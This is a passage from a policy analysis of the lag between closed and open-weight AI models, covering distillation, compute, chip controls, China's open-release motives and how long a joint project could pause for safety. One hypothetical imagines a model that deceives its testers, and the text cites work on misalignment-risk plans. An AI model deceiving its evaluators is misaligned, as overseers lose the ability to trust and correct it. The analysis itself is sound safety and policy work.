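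There are good reasons to doubt that reading. On Epoch's stricter rule the overall lag is six months, so there is almost no difference to explain. Open models also do badly on private tests in fields where no filter blocks anything, so the difficulty and novelty of the cyber tests may account for the rest. A further complication is that Anthropic says Z.ai deliberately targeted the cyber skills of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's top model. Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind in cyber, so if the campaign took place, it did not bring Z.ai to the frontier.

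The policy researcher Miles Brundage noted in 2026 that good analysis of distillation's effect was lacking, and it largely still is. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from distillation gains. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (September 2026), Lambert and the head of Epoch AI's insights team discussed whether distillation explains the gap, and Lambert wrote afterwards that both of them were very uncertain about where AI is heading. Ho's estimate and the cyber comparison provide some evidence, but neither directly measures distillation's effect on the lag.

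A joint project could close this channel more completely than any other, by not selling access to its best models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Weaker measures would probably have less effect. For example, Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, but in *The Distillation Game* the student model still improved when it learned from summaries, though less than when it learned from full reasoning. By not selling access, the project would lose most of its customers. The approach would also work only if the project held a monopoly among closed developers. If a bridge-power project kept its model private while OpenAI and Anthropic went on selling theirs, outsiders would distil those instead.

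### Research, staff and the knowledge that something works

Outsiders also benefit from research that frontier developers publish. Google and OpenAI developed many of the ideas behind every current language model, including the Transformer design and the first reasoning models. Frontier developers borrow from outsiders too. DeepSeek published an attention method that reduces the memory a model needs, as well as a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Ho points out that large laboratories can copy the work of small ones, especially when their models are open. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

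Nobody has measured how many months publication saves outside developers, but the way they use computing power suggests its benefit is limited. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if published papers contained the answers. Even a developer that fully understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

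A secretive project could stop its own researchers from publishing, and much of the frontier's work is already secret. Outsiders could still publish work for each other to use. Chinese laboratories reportedly take DeepSeek's open base model, which has been through only the first and most expensive stage of training, and catch up by improving the later stages. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* gives this account second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how much the laboratories owe to DeepSeek. If the account is right, outsiders would keep one of their most important sources even if the frontier became secret.

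There is less evidence about how staff moves affect the gap. Researchers carry knowledge of what worked and, often more usefully, of what failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count returnees and espionage among China's sources of knowledge. But higher pay draws most researchers to the frontier labs. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, by Ho's figures, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So staff moves probably help the frontier at least as much as outsiders. A joint project could vet its staff and restrict where they work next, though strict rules would make it harder to recruit from many countries. It could also weaken outside developers by hiring their best people.

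Rivals can sometimes reproduce a result once they know it is possible. Google DeepMind at first released little about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less computing power. Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in each era of language models, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out which advances mattered and rebuild them. They note that OpenAI's publications and hiring had pointed towards reasoning even before o1 came out.

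These two cases put a rough limit on what secrecy can achieve, because the imitators lacked the original recipe in both. They could, however, study a finished system or its outputs, and a project that never sold its models would give away less. Hiding the existence of a new capability would be much harder, because governments would use the model, and outsiders would learn from any announced safety pause that there was something to find.

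### Computing power

Computing power is the most important resource that outsiders must supply for themselves, and most are short of it. Abecassis and colleagues base the American share of about three quarters on a count of chips in large computing clusters in October 2025. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000. A commentary on the website PodRocket cites Epoch AI figures that put Google's share at about 25%, Meta's and OpenAI's at 11% each, and Anthropic's at 6%. Each of these shares is far larger than any Chinese laboratory's.

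The gap in computing power is wider between companies than between countries. The United States has nearly five times as many chips as China by this count, but in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. China seems to spread its chips over many firms. If it concentrated them in one or two, the best Chinese developer could move closer to the American ones without any more chips.

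The gap in training compute is similar. Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model, and labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
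| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about one-eleventh of the computing power. Grok 4 used over eighty times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5 and scored no higher. Evidently a careful developer can get by with far less computing power than a wasteful one uses.

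Full access to a frontier laboratory's outputs and knowledge did not give OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, an obvious advantage. OpenAI could train it on the outputs of its closed models without limit, and its staff knew how they had built those models. Yet it scored 141, while an open Qwen model from the previous month scored 146 with almost the same training compute. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI may have had reasons not to make its free model as strong as it could.

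### Better algorithms, and the money to find them

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the computing power. So open models have improved since 2023 mainly through better methods and data, including any data their developers took from closed models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. It also found that the amount of text open developers train on per weight grows by a factor of 3.1 each year.

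DeepSeek's research suggests that a shortage of chips sometimes makes developers more inventive, but Ho doubts that this makes up for the shortage. Researchers need large amounts of computing power to test whether an idea still works in a bigger model, and some improvements, including the Transformer, save more in larger training runs. He thinks that developers with plenty of chips probably find new methods faster. Coding is a partial exception. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind in coding, because developers can learn from public code and check a model's programs automatically without relying on a closed model.

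Money will become a harder limit. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. An outsider that continued to work with a tenth of the leader's resources would then need a cluster costing about $2 billion. A start-up would struggle to pay for that, but Alibaba or a government could easily afford it, and China spent nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Rising costs are therefore likely to reduce the number of outside developers well before eliminating them, and one good open model is enough to set the minimum capability available to everyone.

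### What chip controls have done to the lag

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers still closed most of the gap between their best models and the best American ones before losing some ground, which suggests that the restrictions did not work quickly. SCSP, reading from Epoch's chart, puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025.

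This doesn't show that the controls failed. Nobody knows how close Chinese models would be without them, and developers can work for years with chips they bought earlier. Chinese companies also get around the controls through smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, the record shows the effect of controls that were partly evaded, and a joint project whose members enforced them strictly might achieve more.

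Ho guesses, again with low confidence, that the gap in computing power has stayed roughly constant and that this has kept the capability gap roughly constant too. He thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and China's difficulties making its own chips. Some Chinese developers share this view, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may even be widening. After that, the outlook depends on how soon China can make competitive chips, which a joint project has little influence over.

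### Would secrecy or concentration widen the gap?

Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to widen the gap by stopping open releases. That is a prediction about what developers will publish, not what they can build. The leading open models come from China, so the prediction would come true only if Beijing agreed. A joint project might widen the gap without Beijing's help, either by cutting off what outsiders borrow or by concentrating so much computing power in one place that outsiders could not keep up.

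The lag has hardly changed in two years, which seems to be the strongest argument for the opposite prediction, that outsiders' own research and chips would hold it steady. But throughout that time outsiders could buy access to closed models and study what those models did, so we would expect a steady lag whether or not they depend on borrowing.

Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, believes the change has already begun. He notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the latest Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. He attributes the lead partly to American companies' efforts to limit the spread of their capabilities and partly to their use of AI to speed up their research. However, Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder and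 more private tests, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. Much of the apparent change may therefore come from the new tests.

Secrecy alone would probably add some months to the lag over a year or two. Distillation seems to save outsiders a good deal of computing power, but AlphaFold 2 and o1 show how quickly capable rivals can rebuild a result once they know it is possible. Concentrating computing power in the project could widen the gap more. If the project's training runs were three to ten times larger than today's, as MacAskill proposes, an outsider with a tenth of the frontier's computing power would fall to between a thirtieth and a hundredth of it. None of the successful open models in Epoch's table has faced a disadvantage that large against an efficient rival.

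To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to track both the lag and the ratio of computing power after the closed developers withdrew public access. If the lag grew while the ratio stayed the same, that would mean outsiders had depended on borrowing. If the lag grew only in step with the ratio, concentration would be the cause. If it stayed flat even though public access had ended and the ratio had risen, outsiders could sustain themselves. With *b* at a quarter, the gap would grow from 8 points to 11.5 in a year, which is barely outside the current margin of error, so researchers would need at least a year to find out. Mythos Preview might have provided an early test, but Anthropic began selling the closely related Fable within a few months, in June 2026.

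A laboratory could measure distillation's contribution much sooner. It could take a large open base model and complete its training twice with the same computing power, once with outputs from a closed frontier model and once without. Dividing the difference in the two versions' scores on private tests by the frontier's rate of 14 points a year would give the first direct estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag.

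## Why do outsiders publish their weights, and do states use this against rivals?

A developer that can build a nearly frontier model still has to choose to publish its weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. The developer has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to publish. If it publishes, it loses sales, because any hosting company can then offer the same model for less.

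If a developer could earn *R* from a closed model and would keep a share *k* of that income after publishing the weights, publishing loses it (1 − *k*)*R*. Publishing is worthwhile if the other benefits, such as publicity, recruits or sales of another product, are worth more than that. A company that trails the frontier could usually earn little from a closed model, so smaller benefits are enough.

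Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, reasoned similarly in March 2024, when the company's Kimi models were still closed. He thought that open-sourcing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it "to stir things up". Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K2 and its successors. Kotasthane and colleagues recount that in August 2025 Yang attributed the change partly to belief and partly to market strategy. He said that publishing the weights did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that wants to train a legal assistant on K2.

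### What developers get in return

Publishing weights can win over customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company, because they can download the model and keep their data on their own computers. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, has said that DeepSeek-R1's fame changed management's mind, and that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on Z.ai's own servers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company has to expand the cake before taking a bite of it.

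Openness has brought Chinese developers many users. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to competing models, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the figure probably overstates the change in the wider market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared.

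Alibaba has a different reason to publish, because it sells cloud computing. Making Qwen models free encourages more people to use them, and those users need computers to run them on, which Alibaba can rent out. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company benefits this way, and that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on Qwen, but cloud sales were growing everywhere during the AI boom, and it's unclear from the total how much of the growth came from free models.

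Nvidia sells chips, and Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, explains that its interest in open models comes from wanting to avoid dependence on a few powerful customers who could design their own chips. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could publish its Llama models without losing sales of model access, and doing so put pressure on rivals that depended on such sales. But this did not commit Meta to staying open. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

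Publishing weights also helps with recruiting. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described open source as more cultural than commercial and said that it "attracts talent". DeepSeek pays its researchers far less than OpenAI or Anthropic does, so its reputation among engineers matters a lot. Papers alone would earn it some of that reputation, but outsiders can check a model's quality more easily when they can run it.

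A developer that is short of chips can publish its weights so that other companies can serve the model on theirs. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. It published the weights on 27 July, which let any company with enough hardware host the model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes this as unlocking computing capacity that others have paid for.

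Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies, and to Alibaba, which has the most chips in China and publishes the most models. Their evidence counts against scarcity as the main cause across the industry, but it doesn't show that Moonshot had enough chips of its own, and publishing a model lets a small company use idle capacity elsewhere. Alibaba's cloud business gives it a reason to publish models regardless of how many chips it owns.

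Chinese developers also learn from each other's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, compares them to a study group and says they "cannot win on a closed-source basis". If the strongest members stopped publishing, the others would have less to learn from and less reason to keep publishing themselves.

Some Chinese companies have already decided that closed models earn more. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba, where the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer. As *R* grows, we should expect more companies to have the same dispute.

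### How a state could use open models as a spoiler

None of these motives requires a government. But a government whose developers cannot lead might still see an advantage in paying for open models, to deny its rivals the rewards of leading. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* attributes this strategy to China, which it describes as removing the profit that makes the frontier worth reaching. Spelled out, the strategy would work as follows:

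1. A bloc of states lacks the chips to lead, and its developers stay some months behind the frontier.
2. Its governments pay part of the cost of training, through investment or cheap computing power, and the developers publish the weights.
3. Hosting companies everywhere sell access for little more than the cost of running the chips. Developers in the leading bloc cut their prices or lose customers, and have less to spend on their next models.
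4. The leading bloc can no longer decide who has the capabilities that the free models provide.
5. Other countries build their services on the free models and have less reason to accept the leading bloc's terms, including the terms for joining a joint project.

Whether this is rational depends first on what the sponsor gives up. If its companies could sell closed models abroad at a high price, giving them away would be an expensive way to hurt a rival. The strategy also works only if the leading developers depend on selling access to their models, since a tax-funded project can survive lower prices. And the sponsor has to keep funding new releases, because customers will return to paid models if the free ones stop improving.

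Publishing weights also puts the sponsor's own security at risk, because criminals and hostile states can use them against it and rival developers can study them. Only the risk beyond what attackers can already do with existing models matters. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this added risk is small, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough computing power, already has stronger models.

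That argument is more convincing about the United States than about criminals. Criminals can rent chips by the hour and do not need to serve millions of users. Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and its successors will presumably do better.

The sponsor's aims therefore conflict. A model closer to the frontier takes more income from the leader, but it is also more dangerous in the hands of the sponsor's enemies. Even a sponsor that publishes weights to hurt the leader would, if careful, keep publishing models that are good at office work and programming but hold back the ones that are best at hacking or biology.

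### What China's government has done

Three explanations of China's open models are easy to confuse. Under state sponsorship, the government pays for publication or orders it. Under state tolerance, the government could stop publication but chooses not to. Under private strategy, companies publish for their own reasons. More than one may apply at once. But if open releases stopped being profitable, a sponsoring government would keep them going, whereas a tolerant one would let companies stop publishing their weights.

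Chinese official statements clearly favour openness. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models. He adds that Xi paired it with a call for security and controllability, and concludes that the government wants both but has not settled how to balance them.

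Diplomacy provides the best support for the spoiler theory. At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up. Xi promised 5,000 training places. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept their technical standards and rules. His argument is close to step 5, but he is an academic and cannot speak for the government. Winning friends in poorer countries is also enough of a motive without any wish to reduce American companies' income.

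The evidence that state money leads developers to publish their weights is weaker. DeepSeek's investors include a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to Fortune (2026). Provincial governments also offer vouchers covering 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model, but Kotasthane and colleagues do not report that recipients must publish their weights in return. Liang defended open source in a 2024 interview, well before the fund invested, so state money did not give him the idea.

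The order of events also suggests that the government followed the companies. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the government had any part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the world's admiration for R1 persuaded officials to encourage open releases and to put off any control over weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a more coherent strategy in which free models spread quickly, users improve them, and their use in Chinese factories yields data for better ones. This may well be how the system works now, but it is much harder to show that anyone designed it, especially as ByteDance and Alibaba remain free to keep models closed.

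Cheung and Wang add two domestic reasons for official support. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data without fear that a supplier will cut them off, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to a model whose weights they have. These reasons explain why Beijing wants Chinese organisations to have the weights, but not why developers publish them worldwide, since a developer could license its weights only to Chinese customers.

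The Chinese government clearly at least tolerates these releases. Webster notes that it could stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, by law or otherwise, and that it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. The evidence as a whole suggests that private companies began releasing weights for commercial reasons, and that the government then found the releases useful and encouraged them. Chinese open models may take income from American developers, as a state trying to undermine its rivals would want, but nobody has produced a plan or order that states this as the aim.

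### Signs of restriction in 2026

Beijing began to consider limits in mid-2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. The Financial Times reported that the talks also covered whether foreigners should remain free to download Chinese weights.

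On 16 October, the ministries of commerce (MOFCOM) and science followed with a formal proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. MOFCOM took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, before the rules were final.

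The draft controls would restrict open releases only lightly. China's commerce ministry said developers who open-source a listed AI technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they filed for it. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. They would also exempt access through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. The ministry promised members of WAICO extra help with exports, which would make access to Chinese technology a benefit of membership.

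Stricter parts of the draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require licences for AI that helps find security flaws. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the rules would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data". The same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights.

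If Beijing adopts the draft, developers will need a licence to publish a listed technology, and the ministry will be able to stop a release simply by no longer granting licences automatically. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reached a similar view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing was allowing the outflow to continue while making clear that it could stop it.

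Companies have become more cautious too, as Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will rate each model on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. The table is based on *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

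| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best existing open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", protective measures, tests without outside safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
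| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the critical thresholds, and approval by the ethics committee |

Because the lower tiers are relative to what other developers have released, the policy will become looser as they publish stronger models. If Moonshot released a model better at hacking, DeepSeek could release anything weaker than that model under standard procedures. The comparison with closed models covers those that customers can reach through an API, so if American developers stopped selling their best models, DeepSeek's would reach the strictest tier sooner. The policy leaves a lot to DeepSeek's judgement, since it sets no numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its full safety analysis.

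### The United Arab Emirates and the United States

The United Arab Emirates is a clearer case of state sponsorship. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, published the Falcon 40B model in 2023 and made it free for commercial use. The government later announced $300 million for a foundation to support the Falcon models. In 2025 a state university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

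The Emirates can hardly intend these models to ruin American developers, because a state-backed Emirati fund has invested in OpenAI and the country is building a large data centre with American partners. The models have also been too far behind the frontier to take much business from anyone. The country more likely wants prestige, local expertise and support for Arabic.

The US government encourages open models partly to compete with China's. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. A month later, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, to build open models for science. That is less than a third of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate the leading training run of 2025 cost. At that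 level, public money can support research and training, but companies will have to produce nearly all the strong American open models.

### What would end the supply

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors that the company would "likely" keep its most advanced models open and that doing so was compatible with making money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. But DeepSeek has since taken on outside shareholders and made the release of its strongest models conditional on safety tests.

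Kotasthane and colleagues expect the Chinese government to start gradually restricting the publication of weights from about late 2028. They think it will wait until the market has shrunk to between five and eight large companies, foreign customers depend on Chinese cloud services, and developers elsewhere can keep prices low without Chinese help. It might then impose a six-month delay on publication, or require licences for models above some level of capability.

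Restrictions could come sooner. China has registered 820 language models, but only a handful of companies build models near the frontier, so the government does not need to wait for hundreds of weaker ones to disappear. It also gains less by waiting for foreign customers to become dependent, because they can keep using models they have already downloaded. Security concerns could lead Beijing to act well before commercial ones do. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely, but he considers cyber threats to Chinese interests a plausible trigger. A serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese open model would probably change policy more than any market shift.

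Commercial success would discourage publishing more slowly. If Chinese developers caught up with the frontier or earned more from paid access, they would lose more by publishing, and the quarrel at Alibaba suggests that some managers already think so. Companies that sell cloud computing or chips have more lasting reasons to support openness, because they profit when models are used, whoever developed them.

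Open releases would continue even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights. Without Chinese models, the best open model on 1 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's index was less than three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap might widen later, since American open developers also learn from Chinese releases, but Amazon has the same reason to publish as Alibaba, because both sell cloud computing. Open models would stop improving only if Beijing and Washington both prevented their companies from publishing and no other country had a developer able to take their place.

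## Would open releases force a joint project to keep advancing?

According to the floor argument, a joint project that stops advancing must start again before outsiders catch up. Once we assume how fast outsiders move when the frontier ahead of them has stopped, working out when they would catch up is mostly arithmetic. Whether the project would then have to advance depends on why it wanted the lead.

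### The case that a pause cannot last

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer can slow down without anyone else's agreement. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down while it is still ahead and spending the time on safety work, or it can drop out of the race and let others overtake it. The idea of burning a lead goes back at least to July 2017, the date of a list later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*.

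On one view, a joint project can pause only until outside developers catch up, whether or not its safety work is finished. Suppose the project halts because its newest model has deceived its testers, and its researchers need a year to find out why. If outside developers publish an equally strong model after eight months, anyone can download a system that may have the same fault, four months before the project understands it. The outside developers will meanwhile have started on the next model. The project will have no experience of systems at that level, so it will be badly placed to warn about them, and its members' finance ministers will ask what the pause is achieving.

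In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and they asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories experience this pressure directly, but much of it comes from other closed companies competing for the same customers and investors. A tax-funded project might face less of it.

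A pause could also encourage outsiders to speed up. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power concentrated in a single project is what counts, and puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced computing power at barely 1%. If the Chinese government saw the joint project pause, it would have an unusually good reason to pool its companies' chips.

MacAskill's answer, in his note for Forethought, is for the project to get much further ahead first by paying for larger training runs, preferably starting fairly soon. On current trends he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he thinks governments might struggle to put even that much into one project, let alone ten times as much. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. Both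 proposals rest on the main premise of the floor argument, that a project needs a lead to have time for safety, so a project that followed them would have to advance quickly before it could stop.

### What a leader can afford in the race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who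 wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which works out as

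*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

The model supports the view that open releases would force a joint project to keep advancing, because a leader with a small lead takes few precautions even though it would prefer to take more. It also suggests that open releases raise the risk of disaster by adding teams and by showing everyone how capable the outside AI models are. With full enmity and μ set at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the average risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for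 five.

Under the formula, a project could also reduce a rival's enmity, which has the same effect as extending the project's lead. MacAskill would reserve 10% of his project's equity for countries that refrain from frontier training, and would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. But his offer goes to governments, while most of the outsiders who publish strong models are companies.

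The race model treats trailing teams as harmless, because the race ends when one team wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This is an important mismatch with open releases, since an open-weight AI model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. The race model also doesn't include time, so a project can't use it to estimate how many months it could stop for.

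### How long a lead would last

Suppose the project's lead *D* is 8 points, the average gap that Epoch AI found between the best closed and open models in early 2026, and the frontier rises by *g* = 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. If outsiders keep improving at that pace after the project stops, they reach the project's level after *D*/*g*, or about 7 months.

Open models have improved at roughly that pace, by Epoch AI's scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that rate, the pause budget would be 8 months.

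Outsiders who learn partly from the frontier would slow down as they approached it, because there would be less left to copy. To represent this, let them gain *a* points a month from their own work and *b* times the current gap from borrowing. (Here *b* is a monthly rate, whereas earlier it stood for a share of outsiders' gains.) Assume that *a* is 0.5. While the frontier was moving and the gap stayed at 8 points, outsiders must have been gaining 1.17 points a month, so 0.5 + 8*b* = 1.17 and *b* is about 0.083. Once the project stops, the gap *G* shrinks according to

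d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *bG*)

Starting from a gap of *D*, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*D* + *a*/*b*) e^(−*bt*) − *a*/*b*

and the gap reaches zero at

*t* = (1/*b*) ln(1 + *bD*/*a*) = 12 × ln(2.33) ≈ 10 months

Outsiders would gain about 1.1 points in the first month of the pause and about half a point in the last. If, on the day it stopped, the project also cut off everything outsiders could borrow, they would gain only *a* points a month throughout, and the pause budget would be *D*/*a*, or 16 months.

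Nobody has measured *a*. The assumed value of 0.5 implies that outsiders owe a little over half of their current pace to the frontier. If *a* were 0.25, the pause budget would be 13 months with borrowing and 32 without. If *a* were 1, the figures would be about 7 and 8 months, and cutting off access would make little difference. The uncertainty about borrowing therefore matters much more for a project that plans to close itself off than for one that keeps selling access.

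The 7-month result and Epoch AI's headline lag of four months both come from the same 8-point gap. The 7-month result is longer because the pause budget runs until the estimated scores are equal, while Epoch uses a lenient rule for calling two models level. Four months is closer to when the project could no longer be confident that it was ahead.

The pause budget can also change suddenly. In late July 2026, the best closed model on Epoch's index was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and the best open one was GLM-5.2, at 152.0. That 10.5-point gap equalled nine months of progress at the frontier's pace. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the gap fell to about 5 points and the pause budget to between four and five months. A project that had begun a nine-month pause the day before would have lost about half of its pause budget. A project would need to plan for the models that outsiders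 are still training, and it may know little about them. Its own unreleased models would give it some extra margin.

A larger lead helps less when outsiders can borrow. Doubling the lead to 16 points would double the constant-pace budget to nearly 14 months, but with borrowing it would extend the budget only from 10 months to just under 16, because a wider gap leaves outsiders more to copy.

### One long pause, several short ones, or a permanent halt

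In Plan C of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a leading company two to nine months to spend on safety, and he expects a fast and possibly "janky" handover of work to AI systems. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan A, which depends on strong international cooperation, allows ten years. A joint project with a 7-month pause budget would fall within the range for Plan C's single company, despite having many governments behind it. If the project closed itself off and *a* really were 0.5, it would have 16 months, which is near the bottom of the Plan B range.

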